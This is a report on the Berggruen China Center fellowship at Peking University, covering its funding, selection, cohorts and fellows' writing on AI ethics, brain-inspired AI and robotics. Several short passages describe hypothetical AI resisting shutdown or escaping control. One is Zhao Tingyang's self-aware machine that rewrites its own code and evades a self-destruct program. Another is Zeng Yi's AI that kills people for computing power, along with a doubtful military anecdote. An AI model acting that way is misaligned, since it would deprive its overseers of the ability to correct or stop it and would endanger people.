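# The Berggruen Institute China Center fellowship and its fellows on AI and technology

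## How the fellowship is funded, awarded and organized

The Berggruen China fellowship is a one-year, part-time appointment at the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University, in Beijing. The Center, also called the Berggruen Institute China Center, is a joint venture between the university and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. Fellows receive a stipend and pursue their own projects, which usually connect science or technology with philosophy. Since 2018, fellows have included philosophers, neuroscientists, a roboticist, a novelist and a lawyer, and many have worked on artificial intelligence.

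Nicolas Berggruen, an investor, founded the institute in 2010 to develop ideas about political, economic and social institutions. It awards an annual $1 million prize to a thinker, publishes the magazine *Noema* and runs fellowships in several countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Think tank expands into philosophical and cross-cultural studies, plans $1-million prize* (2015), the institute had just set up a philosophy and culture center under Daniel Bell, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most of the center's first eight fellows were spending a term at Stanford before going on to Chinese universities. An early call for applications on the philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way offered fellowships of up to two years, with one year at a leading British or American university and one at a leading Chinese university. The later Beijing fellowship mostly pays people who already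 work in China rather than sending scholars there.

### The Center and its money

The Berggruen Institute and the university announced their joint center on 11 June 2018, and it opened on 19 December. The institute committed $25.5 million to establish it. In its announcement, the institute said the money would support a fellowship program, lectures and symposia, and a schedule of public events, but not how the money would be divided or how many years it would cover.

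Stipends can account for only a small part of that sum. Each fellow now gets 200,000 yuan, roughly $30,000, so the six fellows for 2026–2027 cost 1.2 million yuan. If all 31 appointments in the table below had carried the same stipend, the total would be 6.2 million yuan, less than 4 percent of the commitment. The table has gaps, but a few missing names would add little. Presumably the Center spends the rest on staff, events, books and exhibitions, or has not spent it yet.

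The Center has had two co-directors from the beginning, one from the Berggruen Institute and one from Peking University. Song Bing, whom the institute hired to lead its work in China, has always held the institute's post, and Liu Zhe now holds the university's. In the institute's 2025 annual report on China, which they both signed, they reported that the Center had moved in March 2025 to a permanent home at Yannan Garden No. 54, on the university's campus.

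In 2018 the planned subjects were AI, gene editing, global governance and globalization. The Center now sorts its work under three themes, which the Berggruen Institute's *Berggruen China Center at Peking University, Beijing* sets out:

- Frontier Science, Technology, and Philosophy covers what AI, cognitive science and biology mean for the way people understand minds, life and themselves.
- Creative Futures brings in novelists, artists and curators as well as engineers, to imagine where such technologies lead.
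- Ancient Wisdom and Planetary Governance applies classical thought to world order. Its best-known project concerned *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea of the world as a single political whole.

Every applicant must propose a project under one of these three headings, which are broad enough that few serious AI projects would fall outside them.

### Applying

Peking University (2026) posted the call for 2026–2027 on 4 March 2026, in Chinese and English. Applicants had until 31 May to email a curriculum vitae, a project statement of up to 1,000 words, and an account of their most important book, chapter or article and its relevance to the Center. They could work in any field but needed the highest degree in it or equivalent expertise.

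In the project statement, applicants explain what they propose to do and describe their past work most relevant to the three themes. A full proposal covers the specific problem, the line of research, a schedule for the whole year, and a plan for working with the Center to bring the ideas to the public.

A review committee and an academic advisory council then consider the applications. The council makes the final choice, and successful applicants hear by 31 July. The council's chairs are Lin Jianhua, a chemist and former president of Peking University, and Roger Ames, an American philosopher who led the *tianxia* project. The council grew from five members to eight in 2025, when Wu Hong, Chen Dayue and Peng Feng, all Peking University professors, joined. The institute's announcements of new fellows do not list the review committee's members or criteria.

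The Center pays the stipend monthly, and fellows pay their own income tax on it. In return, each fellow negotiates a contribution to the year's program, such as short essays, events or an initiative of their own. The Chinese text specifies non-academic articles. Fellows must also attend the Center's gatherings, and those who live outside Beijing have to plan visits. The Center provides their lodging and, according to the Chinese text, pays their fares. There is no mention in the call of a laboratory budget or release from teaching. The fellowship gives a professor with a full-time post some time and an audience, but it would not pay for a new experimental program.

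The Center has held more than 40 events in its public seminar series since March 2019, in person and by live stream. The Berggruen Institute noted that in 2021 the Beijing fellows also met every month with their counterparts in Los Angeles.

The Berggruen Institute counted 153 applications for 2025–2026 and appointed four fellows, an acceptance rate of 2.6 percent. For 2026–2027 it counted 200 applications and appointed six fellows, or 3 percent. Applications grew by almost a third, but the acceptance rate rose slightly because there were two more places.

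Seven of the ten people chosen in these two rounds already worked at Peking University (three of the four in the first round and four of the six in the second). Without a breakdown of the applicants, we can't tell whether insiders had better odds or simply applied in larger numbers, so the 3 percent rate is not a reliable estimate of an outside applicant's chances.

### How the program opened up

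The Berggruen Institute seems to have invited the first fellows. For 2018–2019 it announced its three Beijing fellows as part of one worldwide class, alongside scholars at Stanford, Harvard and other American universities. It wrote that it had chosen them for "impactful contributions to their respective fields" and did not mention applications to Beijing. The announcements for the next two years followed the same pattern. In 2021 the Center's fellows were announced separately, again with no mention of a competition.

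The earliest known open call for the Beijing program, the Berggruen Institute's *Now Accepting Applications for 2024-25 Beijing Fellowships*, dates from 2024 and has the same stipend, 31 May deadline and two questions as the 2026 call. Applicants in 2024 also had to explain how their best work had corrected a misconception, advanced thinking or filled a gap in knowledge, which the 2026 call no longer required. There may have been an earlier competition, since there was a 2023–2024 cohort.

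Between 2024 and 2026, the English description of the Center dropped its reference to Chinese thinkers. The 2024 call described a center that engages "China's most outstanding thinkers", a phrase from the founding announcement. The English version that Peking University posted in 2026 refers to "outstanding thinkers on its global platform". The Chinese text on the same page still describes the Center's purpose as bringing together outstanding Chinese thinkers (杰出的中国思想家). The Berggruen Institute's own English posting, *Call for Application*, omits the description of the Center. The eligibility rules mention no nationality in either language.

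The Center had appointed fellows from abroad before the English wording changed. Sebastian Sunday Grève, a fellow in 2020–2021, had come to Peking University by way of Oxford and Germany, but he already held a post there when he became a fellow. For 2024–2025 the Center appointed Zhao Jingyi (Jenny Zhao), a research fellow in Cambridge. She said in her college's announcement, Clare Hall's *Dr Jenny Zhao named Berggruen Fellow* (2024), that she would stay in Cambridge and take part in some of the Center's events. Herman Cappelen, of the University of Hong Kong, followed in 2025–2026. Zhao and Cappelen are the only two known fellows whose main post was outside mainland China. All six of the 2026–2027 fellows work on the mainland, so although the program is open to foreign applicants, it is not yet an international one.

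### The cohorts

| Cohort | Fellows and disciplines |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Zhao Tingyang (philosophy), Gan Chunsong (Confucian philosophy), Zeng Yi (brain-inspired AI) |
| 2019–2020 | Zeng Yi (brain-inspired AI), Wang Yangming (molecular medicine), He Huaihong (ethics) |
| 2020–2021 | Bai Shunong (plant biology), Duan Weiwen (philosophy of science and technology), Hao Jingfang (science fiction, economics), Lu Qiaoying (philosophy of biology), Sebastian Sunday Grève (philosophy) |
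| 2021–2022 | Chen Haidan (medical ethics and law), Chen Xiaoping (robotics), Ge Jianqiao (brain science), Li Chenjian (neurology), Liu Xiaoli (philosophy of cognitive science), Zhang Xianglong (philosophy) |
| 2022–2023 | Chen Xia (Daoist philosophy), Lu Xiaoyu (international relations); probably incomplete |
| 2023–2024 | No names known |
| 2024–2025 | Zhang Xiaoxing (philosophy), Zhao Jingyi (comparative philosophy); probably incomplete |
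| 2025–2026 | Herman Cappelen (philosophy), Liang Xitong (neuroscience), Lü Zhi (conservation biology), Ma Lei (biomedical computing) |
| 2026–2027 | Cao Jianfeng (law), Fu Xinyi (Buddhist philosophy), Luo Huan (cognitive neuroscience), Tang Hao (computer science), Tao Letian (computational neuroscience), Zhan Yiwen (philosophy) |

The middle rows list few names because the institute stopped publicizing its Beijing cohorts as fully as before. Its introductions to the annual reports for 2022 and 2024 describe conferences, books and exhibitions but list no new fellows. The institute's *Berggruen China Center 2022 Annual Report* records the June 2022 death of Zhang Xianglong, whom it describes as a senior fellow. The names for 2022–2023 come from two profiles on the institute's website, *Xiaoyu Lu* and *Xia Chen*. A third profile, *Xiaoxing Zhang*, supplies one of the two names for 2024–2025.

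The table lists the novelist Hao Jingfang as a 2020–2021 fellow, although sources differ on the year. The heading of her Berggruen Institute profile, *Jingfang Hao*, gives 2019–2020. But the Institute announced her with the class of 2020–2021, and the Berggruen Research Center's *Year-end Review from Berggruen China Center*, a letter to supporters from the end of 2020, includes her among the fellows welcomed that year. The table follows the announcement and the letter because both date from that time.

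The Berggruen Institute's profile *Huaihong He* dates He Huaihong's fellowship to 2019–2020, but the institute's announcement of that year's class does not include him. No other source gives a different date, so this report uses the one in his profile. His absence from the announcement also suggests that the early press releases were not complete lists.

### An American institute on a Chinese campus

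Nicolas Berggruen said in 2018 that he wanted a place for "linking the East and West" that drew on Chinese perspectives. University officials spoke of international collaboration on research into frontier technologies. In practice, the institute got a base at one of China's most prestigious universities and access to scholars it could hardly have recruited from Los Angeles, while the university got foreign money and a well-connected partner.

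The institute already had political connections in China. It had academic partners at Tsinghua and Fudan universities, and it took part in the Understanding China conferences, organized by a Chinese policy institute under Zheng Bijian. In its founding announcement, the institute pointed out that these meetings brought its advisers together with President Xi Jinping. The Peking University Education Foundation (USA)'s version of the same text, *Berggruen Institute and Peking University Announce New Hub for Research & Dialogue* (2018), omits that sentence and puts the university's name first in the Center's name. These are minor differences between two partners' edits of a shared press release for their own readers.

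In exchange, the institute shares control with the university. The university provides the site and one of the two directors. Its former president co-chairs the council that picks the fellows, and the council's three newest members come from its faculty, as do 18 of the 31 known appointments. Chinese law places public universities under the leadership of a Communist Party committee. None of this shows that anyone has vetoed a fellow or a topic, but a center so dependent on its host has good reason to choose subjects the host is comfortable with, even if nobody objects to the alternatives.

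The choice of themes is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. In 2019 the institute as a whole had four programs, on capitalism, geopolitics, the transformation of the human, and the future of democracy. The Beijing center has no theme matching the democracy program, and its approach to governance starts from classical thought. An innocent explanation is also possible, since a center set up to bring out Chinese perspectives has no need to copy the Los Angeles program.

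The Center has addressed some sensitive subjects. In 2020 it held three closed-door workshops on facial recognition and privacy, with philosophers, sociologists, lawyers and researchers from leading AI companies. Meeting in private may have let participants speak more freely, but it also means outsiders cannot judge how far the discussion went.

No independent reporting on the Center's finances or academic freedom is known. The Los Angeles Times article predates the Center by three years, and nearly everything public about the fellowship comes from the institute, the university or people connected with them. There are no reports of interference, but this is weak evidence of independence because no outside reporter is known to have investigated.

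## The first fellows, 2018 to 2020: Chinese philosophy and principles for AI

The Center's work on AI began before it had any fellows. On 27 December 2017, about six months before the formal announcement, the Berggruen Institute's China staff and a humanities institute at Peking University held a meeting on "humanistic machines". Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist who became a fellow in 2021, gave the main lecture. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, replied. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*, Zhao asked whether people need AI to work for them or to think for them. He thought AI might meet everyone's material needs but weaken their relationships with one another, and he saw AI weapons as the greatest danger.

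Some talks at a two-day workshop in March 2018 were more practical, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics*. Luo Dingsheng, a computer scientist at Peking University, discussed robots that care for old people at home. He wanted them to protect privacy, respect the old person's wishes, and strengthen the children's sense of responsibility rather than weaken it.

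Sixteen scholars spoke at another workshop in late March, probably in 2019. Philosophers raised basic questions about the AI revolution, while the scientists thought the most urgent task was to work out an ethics for digital technology. The Berggruen Institute's account of the event, *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, treats it as a fact that AI could not yet threaten humanity's existence.

### *Intelligence and Wisdom*

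Song Bing, the Center's co-director, edited a book based on these discussions, and CITIC Press published it in Chinese in March 2020. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a press release for the book, lists 17 contributors and the questions the Center had asked its guests: what human nature is and whether it is changing; what ethics, if any, should govern relations between people and machines; and which human values machines should have, if they are to have any.

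The Center holds that such questions should come before detailed ethical codes. Song argues in her introduction to the English edition that new technologies affect people's lives in unexpected ways, so the values behind any rules have to be open and adaptable (quoted at length in Di Toro 2026, *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*). She says these values should also cover beings other than humans, perhaps including conscious machines one day, and she proposes harmony and compassion. In her *Noema* essay, *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she adds that people will not create morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective themselves.

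Values this general settle very little. Two engineers could both believe in harmony and compassion and still disagree about whether a nursing robot should tell a woman's family that she has fallen when she has asked it not to. The Center later co-hosted a forum in Hangzhou. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, the organizers asked how to apply principles such as privacy, safety and transparency, which they described as already widely accepted.

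Song also thinks there has been less panic about AI in China than in the West. She attributes this partly to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, none of which places human beings above everything else, and partly to the *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic that treats change as the normal state of the world. She cites no surveys to support this impression, and Zhao, one of her best-known contributors, is very alarmed about AI.

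Springer published the English edition in 2021. It has an introduction and nine chapters, according to *New Book* on Warp, Weft, and Way. Eight chapters come from the Chinese book, and the ninth is a new one by Roger Ames. The chapters left out include those by Zeng Yi and Chen Xiaoping, the two AI scientists who had spoken at the early meetings, so English readers got the philosophers' views without theirs.

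The Berggruen Institute describes three contributors, Stephen Angle, Li Chenyang and Robin Wang, as former Berggruen fellows but does not name their program. They are not among the known fellows of any China cohort. All three write on Chinese philosophy, and the institute has said that its fellowships originally focused on comparative philosophy and religion, so the three probably belonged to that earlier international program rather than the China fellowship.

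### Zhao Tingyang on near and distant dangers

Zhao had worked out much of his argument before his fellowship in 2018–2019. His main paper on AI came out in a Chinese philosophy journal in the first half of 2018, and his chapter in the book covers much of the same material. Jeffrey Ding introduced the paper to English-language readers in *ChinAI Newsletter #14* and identified four near-term worries in it.

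One of Zhao's worries is the self-driving car that must choose between its passenger and a pedestrian who has broken the traffic rules. According to Hou Naizhen's (侯乃禎, 2022) survey of Chinese AI ethics, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, Zhao argues that no rule will satisfy people unless the car can protect both. Another worry is unemployment, more for the loss of meaning than the loss of income, because people who want to work may find nothing to do. The third is that people will lose interest in one another once machines provide every service, and the fourth is AI weapons.

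An essay from Georgetown University's Berkley Center presents the end of necessary work as a gain. It combines Marx's hope that machines will do this work with the Confucian ideal of humane and harmonious relationships. On this view, people freed from drudgery would have more time for creative work and for each other. Zhao's third worry is a direct reply to this view, because he expects the same machines to make people redundant to one another.

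The distant danger is a machine that escapes human control altogether. Zhao's argument about it runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that outperforms people is not dangerous for that reason. Machines are useful because they do some things better than people can.
2. The danger starts with self-awareness, by which Zhao means the ability to reflect on one's own rules and change them. A machine like that could put its own interests first.
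3. Ordinary computers will not become self-aware just by getting more powerful, because no algorithm can change the rules it runs on. Someone would have to build the ability in.
4. Teaching such a machine human values would not make it safe. People disagree about values, and a machine that could rewrite itself would probably delete any code that served humans at its own expense.
5. No one should develop a technology that could destroy humanity. Here Zhao draws on *shengsheng*, the idea in the *Book of Changes* that life should continue and flourish.

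Zhao concludes that people should not build self-aware superintelligence. If they do, he wants abundant energy, so that humans and machines need not compete for it, and a program that destroys the machine if it tampers with its own code. But he admits that the machine might get around this program, or destroy itself after people had come to depend on it, so only a ban would be fully safe. He thinks a ban would need a world political system, which he calls *tianxia*, because companies and countries can each gain from taking a risk that is bad for everyone.

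The second premise is the weakest. A machine without self-awareness can do great harm if it pursues a badly chosen goal competently enough. In 2025, Zeng Yi gave the example of an AI that is told to finish a huge calculation by any means and eliminates people to get their computers. Zhao holds that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness. That may be true of a machine they can switch off, but Zeng's machine would have a reason to stop them, since it could not finish the calculation once switched off.

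Qin Zizhong (秦子忠) objects in *人工智能的心智及其限度* that Zhao defines human self-awareness without showing how a machine could acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Regulators could not enforce the ban without such a test. Qin proposes one based on the idea that a mind ranks the things it values in a consistent order.

Parts of the third premise also look dated. Zhao thought that a computer asked for the last digit of pi would go on calculating forever, whereas a person would see that the question has no answer. Today's chatbots reply that there is no last digit. This doesn't refute Zhao, because he allowed that people could supply answers to such puzzles in advance, but it makes his example much less convincing.

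Zhao has kept to his main view. Zhou, reviewing *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a Chinese book from 2022, finds that it still contains the self-destruct program, *tianxia* and the focus on self-awareness. Zhao now also suggests that a machine could reinterpret its own programming if it invented a language as rich as a human one. The English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027), includes a reply to the Berggruen Institute's questions about AI and a second part written in response to ChatGPT.

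### Gan Chunsong on learning and the family

Gan, a specialist in Confucianism at Peking University, worries about what relying on machines does to people. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotion, and Order* (2021), his chapter in the English book, opens with how major technologies begin new historical periods. He set out the Confucian problem in a 2019 essay, which Di Toro summarizes.

Gan argues that, for Confucians, nobody is fully human at birth. People become human by learning, which includes learning to restrain their desires and live by the rules of a society. They do this with teachers, and the joys and frustrations along the way are part of what they learn. In Gan's view, AI has no emotions, so a student who learns only from a machine may pick up the information but loses the social part of education.

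He makes a similar argument about the family. Confucian ethics starts with affection between parents and children and extends it to other people. Biotechnology weakens the blood ties and traditional roles this depends on, and AI could take over the family's part in raising children. Gan wants philosophers to work with scientists and bring values such as filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, into the development of technology. He doesn't conclude that scientists should stop their work.

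The best objection comes from within Confucianism. Li Chenyang points out that Confucians have always accepted different degrees of moral attainment, which would allow machines to be moral agents of some kind. He also cites Xunzi, an early Confucian who thought that people are bad by nature and become good only through strict rules and training. If human morality is artificial in this sense, a machine's artificial morality is less odd. Di Toro also discusses other scholars who think that social robots could even help people become better.

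Di Toro doubts that this works. In Chinese thought the *xin*, or heart-mind, is the seat of both thinking and feeling, and it belongs to a body, so she asks whether a being without feelings can have empathy. But Gan's conclusion may hold even if machines can be virtuous. Even a kind and patient robot teacher would leave children with less practice at living with other people. How much less is an empirical question that depends on whether schools use AI alongside teachers or in place of them.

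### He Huaihong on limits to machine power

He Huaihong, an ethicist at Peking University and a fellow in 2019–2020, was concerned with limits on the power of machines. He had translated the American philosopher Robert Nozick and co-translated another, John Rawls, and the Berggruen Institute listed "civilization and desire" among his later interests. In the title of his chapter, he invites readers to think about AI as if they were back in the Axial Age, the period around 500 BC when Confucius, the Buddha and the early Greek philosophers lived. Springer left the chapter out of the English edition, so his views are less accessible abroad than Zhao's or Gan's.

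A clear advantage of limiting power over Zhao's ban is that nobody has to decide whether a machine is self-aware. Even if people cannot predict what a machine will do, they can restrict how much damage it can cause. Another Chinese philosopher, Du Yanyong, made a proposal of this kind in 2016. Hou reports that Du wanted to restrict both where people use AI and how intelligent it may become, because even machines that never surpass humans carry unpredictable risks.

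The main difficulty is that a machine weak enough to be safe may not be very useful. Fang Xudong made this point against a different proposal, a set of Confucian rules for robots, saying that a robot restricted in this way would be just a machine and no longer AI. Chen Xiaoping has argued more generally that holding back an industry because of its problems only delays solving them. One answer is to limit only particular powers, such as control over weapons, but many abilities are hard to separate this way. For example, an AI that can find security flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them.

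### Zeng Yi's comparison of AI principles

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the only AI scientist among the first three fellows and stayed for two years. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, his project was to analyze AI principles from around the world and work out how to build them into AI systems from design to use.

The main result of these years was *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a December 2018 paper by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu that compared 27 sets of principles. Thirteen came from universities, professional bodies and other non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from companies. Zeng listed the Center as one of his affiliations, but the paper credits its support to a project of China's science ministry.

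The researchers left out technical standards and older rules for robots. They took the wording of each document's principles, usually the titles, and added comments where a title was unclear. They then chose keywords for ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and human-level or superhuman AI.

Because documents use different words for the same idea, the researchers expanded the list with word2vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. The program treats the lists as arrows and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each keyword, the researchers added words in order of similarity until they reached one with a clearly different meaning.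 A document covered a topic if it contained any of the topic's words, so one that covered eight of the ten topics scored 80 percent.

Only one document covered all ten topics. Most did not mention human-level or superhuman AI. Companies wrote more than the other groups about collaboration and less about privacy and security, while governments wrote more about security and less about accountability. Zeng and colleagues recommended more attention to safety and long-term planning for advanced AI. They also wanted to replace "human-centered" principles with "harmonious" ones that consider humans and future AI together.

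The differences between the groups are less certain than they look. The sample included only four government documents, of which two were Japanese, one was British, one was European and none was Chinese. If the researchers compared every pair of groups on every topic, they made 30 comparisons, and one or two would appear significant by chance at their threshold. They also suggest that companies avoid privacy because it is a sensitive issue, but a word count cannot show their motive.

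A larger problem is that two documents can cover the same topic and disagree about it. In the paper's examples, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence said that an AI must follow the society's own ethical guidelines to become a "member or a quasi-member of society", while the engineers' association IEEE said that AI should always remain subordinate to human judgment, at least for the foreseeable future. Zeng and colleagues hoped to bring the principles together in one framework, but that would require someone to choose between conflicting positions like these.

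In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University and other partners. Zeng directed the academy's center for AI ethics and helped to draft them. The 15 principles cover the development, use and governance of AI, and include harmony and long-term planning for superintelligence, both of which Zeng's paper had recommended. The following month a national committee on which Zeng sat issued eight more principles, the first of which was "harmony and friendliness". The overlap suggests that his comparison influenced the Beijing document, but no source credits the fellowship with either set of principles.

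### The robot and the mirror

In his other line of research, Zeng tried to build AI modeled on the brain. He described this work, including a mirror test for robots, at the March 2018 workshop, before his fellowship. The idea for the test comes from animal research. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put marks on the faces of anesthetized chimpanzees, and when they woke and saw themselves in a mirror, they touched the marks. Many researchers took this as evidence that chimpanzees recognize themselves.

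In the version that Zeng's team published in 2018, three identical-looking robots moved at random in front of a mirror. Each had already learned how its own movements look, so it could pick out its own reflection as the one whose movements matched those it was making.

The test shows that a robot can connect its movements with what it sees and use that match to tell its body from others. This ability is useful and arguably one ingredient of self-awareness. But the robots passed because the researchers had designed them to learn the match, so their success is little evidence of whether they have any experience of being themselves. Zhao feared machines that could question their own rules, and recognizing its arm in a mirror does not give a robot that ability.

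### Zeng since the fellowship

Zeng is now dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In *Exploring 'Virtue' and Goodness Through Posthuman Minds*, the podcast host Daniel Faggella also introduced him as a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* summarizes a lecture and an interview he gave at a college of Peking University in November 2025.

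He said that current AI processes information without understanding it, and that AI might remain a tool, become a partner or turn into an enemy. He would presumably accept that a system could do a task very well without understanding, so better performance alone will not settle whether he is right on that point. He also said that a superintelligence might regard people the way people regard ants. People rarely think of protecting ants, he noted, and mostly ask what use they are.

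Zeng also thinks AI is already dangerous. As evidence, he described what he called a true military case, in which an AI ordered to eliminate its targets at all costs tried to attack the officer who wanted to stop it. He gave no place or date, and without more detail the story is weak evidence. It closely resembles one that a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told in 2023 and then corrected, explaining that it had been a thought experiment.

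Zeng regards the UN as the only legitimate body that represents all countries fairly, and he wants developed countries to help poorer ones build their own data centers and datasets. In 2018 he hoped to combine the world's AI principles in a single framework, but by 2025 he thought global governance was at risk of failing and preferred agreements on specific problems, such as shared technical standards for protecting privacy.

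## Fellows from 2020 to 2025: robots, brains, fiction and the ethics of technology

From 2020, the Center chose more of its fellows from outside philosophy, including a novelist, a plant biologist, a roboticist and a brain scientist. The fellows' questions also became more specific, moving from Zhao Tingyang's question of whether anyone should build superintelligence to problems such as how a robot can pick up something fragile.

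Two of the 2020 fellows started from biology. Bai Shunong wanted to explain human behavior with a general account of life developed from his nearly forty years of work on plants. Lu Qiaoying studied "minimal cognition", the least that a living thing must be able to do to count as having any kind of mind. The Berggruen Institute said her work might also help people understand artificial thought.

### Duan Weiwen and the "data scar"

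Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed to study how people in China and elsewhere judge the ethics of facial recognition. In June 2021, while a fellow, he spoke on a much broader subject at the Center's Hangzhou forum, and the Berggruen Institute published a detailed summary of the talk.

Duan described people as living under the "gaze of data". Phones and websites record what people do, and whoever holds the records can study people who cannot observe them in return. He called data a new skin on which every contact leaves a trace. An unfavorable trace becomes a "data scar" that the person cannot remove.

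The companies that hold the data do not need to understand users to classify them. If more men than women watch Argentine soccer, Duan said, a system will probably label a user who watches it as male, whatever the user's gender. The platform treats this guess as true because it is useful. It does not need to read private messages either, since the time, length and place of phone calls are usually enough to make such guesses.

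How much this matters depends on what the guess is used for. If 70 percent of the viewers are men, labeling them all male is wrong for 30 percent of them, an error an advertiser can easily tolerate. But a bank that refused loans based on equally inaccurate guesses would treat many people unfairly. Duan worried mainly about uses like the bank's. He asked whether institutions should practice "possibility management", by which he meant using people's past data to decide what opportunities they get, now and later.

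He thought that laws and customs were changing too slowly to deal with this, and called for a new social contract to balance technical progress against risk. But he assumed from the start that future society will be one of data and AI surveillance. People who cannot refuse surveillance can only bargain over its terms, which leaves them in a weak position to negotiate such a contract.

Xu Ke, a legal scholar who spoke at the same forum, had more concrete remedies. Discussing China's Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature passed that August, he listed rights that people should have when a machine makes a decision about them: to know about it, to get an explanation, to refuse, and to have a human step in. Such rights help a person who has noticed a bad decision more than they help the soccer fan, who may never learn that the label exists.

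The companies Duan criticized by name, Google, Facebook and Tesla, were all American. In the published summary he does not mention police use of facial recognition, the hardest case for someone studying the technology in China, though he may have covered it in the Center's closed workshops on the subject. He thought technology could make government more efficient, but he warned against "machine bureaucracies" and against treating every social problem as a technical one.

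### Sunday Grève on Turing

Sebastian Sunday Grève proposed to work on neglected parts of Alan Turing's philosophy of intelligence. Turing, a British mathematician, is best known for the imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Many readers take the game as a definition of thinking, by which a machine can think if and only if it passes.

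Turing's writings as a whole don't fit this reading very well. In a 1948 report, he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If so, a machine may stop seeming intelligent once people learn how it works, even though the machine hasn't changed. That makes it a weaker objection to Turing to say that a chatbot is only doing arithmetic. It also makes the game less useful as an exam, because two judges with different training could reasonably disagree about the same machine.

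In 2022, after the fellowship, Sunday Grève argued in *AI's First Philosopher*, an essay in the magazine *Aeon*, that Turing should be remembered as a philosopher.

### Hao Jingfang's fiction

Hao Jingfang planned to research how technology affects social cognition, or how people understand one another and their society. She had a doctorate in economics and had studied the labor market in the age of AI at a Chinese research foundation. She was already famous for *Folding Beijing*, which won a Hugo Award in 2016. In that story, three social classes take turns using the same ground, and officials keep waste sorting manual because automating it would leave the poorest class without work.

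*Noema* published her story *Critical Condition* in October 2020, as Noema's *Hao Jingfang* records. Its main character, Qian Rui, regrets how he has treated his mother, who is dying in hospital. Then he finds her at home, apparently cured, and has to work out who or what this woman is. The story suits Hao's research topic because it is about how people recognize someone they love and what they do when a technology makes recognition unreliable. But it had already appeared in Chinese in a 2017 collection of her stories about AI, so she did not write it for the fellowship.

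In November 2020 she moderated an online seminar that the Center held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* reports the discussion. Wu Yan, a scholar of science fiction, described how early Chinese stories treated robots as obedient servants. Writers later worried about the moral rules a robot should follow, and then about machines that hide their intentions.

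Another speaker, Sanfeng, argued that novelists had kept up with AI research. Researchers had moved from hand-written rules to neural networks, which learn from examples, and he counted Hao's *Where Are You* among the stories that made the same shift. The novelist Fei Dao compared people and AI to parents and children, because people choose the data from which a machine learns its values. Hao closed the seminar by discussing national character in fiction. She thought that writers who are true to what they have lived and seen will produce it without trying.

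The seminar and the translated story presented AI fiction to the Center's audience, but neither was the research on social cognition she had proposed.

### Chen Xiaoping and robots that tolerate error

Chen Xiaoping directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China. He built KeJia, a household robot, and Jia Jia, a lifelike humanoid. The South China Morning Post's *China’s top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines* calls Jia Jia the "Robot Goddess". His projects have won twelve world titles at RoboCup, an international robotics competition. In 2018 he was asked to set up an ethics committee for the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, according to China Daily's *China hosts conference to promote AI ethical standards* (2019).

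Much of Chen's technical work concerns errors in the models robots use to plan. A robot's model of its surroundings is always slightly wrong. A cup may be a little to the left of where the camera put it, or a piece of food may be softer than expected. Most engineers try to reduce these errors with better sensors and more exact models. Chen's Rong-Cha principle (融差, roughly "absorbing differences") is to design the robot so that errors within a certain range don't matter.

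Picking up tofu is a good example, because the robot will drop the block if it squeezes too gently and crush it if it squeezes too hard. Suppose that a household robot's fingers act like springs. The squeezing force *F* then depends on the stiffness of the fingers *k*, the width of the block *w*, and the gap *g* to which the robot tries to close its fingers:

*F* = *k*(*w* − *g*)

In a hypothetical example, the block needs at least 0.5 newtons of force to stay in the hand and breaks above 2 newtons, and the robot always closes its hand to a gap of 5 millimeters.

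- With stiff fingers (*k* = 1 newton per millimeter), the command works for blocks between 5.5 and 7 millimeters wide. The robot has to measure each block almost perfectly and adjust its grip.
- With soft fingers (*k* = 0.05), the same command works for any block between 15 and 45 millimeters wide. The robot needs to know only that the block falls somewhere in that range.

Softer fingers let the robot tolerate a wider range of errors without a more accurate model. The fingers bend by different amounts for different blocks, which replaces measurement and calculation that the robot would otherwise need.

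Chen's laboratory tested the idea on real grippers. In *The Rong-Cha Based Control Method in Grasping Task*, Wu, Shuai and colleagues (2022), including Chen, sent one unchanged command to a soft gripper. It lifted tofu from 5 to 45 millimeters wide without damage and hard blocks from 5 to 60 millimeters wide. A gripper with springs in its joints did just as well on the hard blocks but managed tofu only between 20 and 40 millimeters wide. The method therefore depends heavily on the choice of gripper, and good control software will not make up for a poor choice.

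It also depends on somebody knowing the limits in advance. Wu and colleagues needed to know the boundaries of the whole class of objects, though not the width of each one. A robot in a kitchen has to recognize that an object belongs to a class it can handle, which the gripper cannot do. Chen's robots get this more general kind of knowledge from what he calls open knowledge, such as instructions and manuals that were not written specially for them.

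Both ideas are older than his fellowship. The paper came out around the time the fellowship ended, but it continued his laboratory's long-running research and was not the project he had proposed to the Center.

### When AI can be relied on

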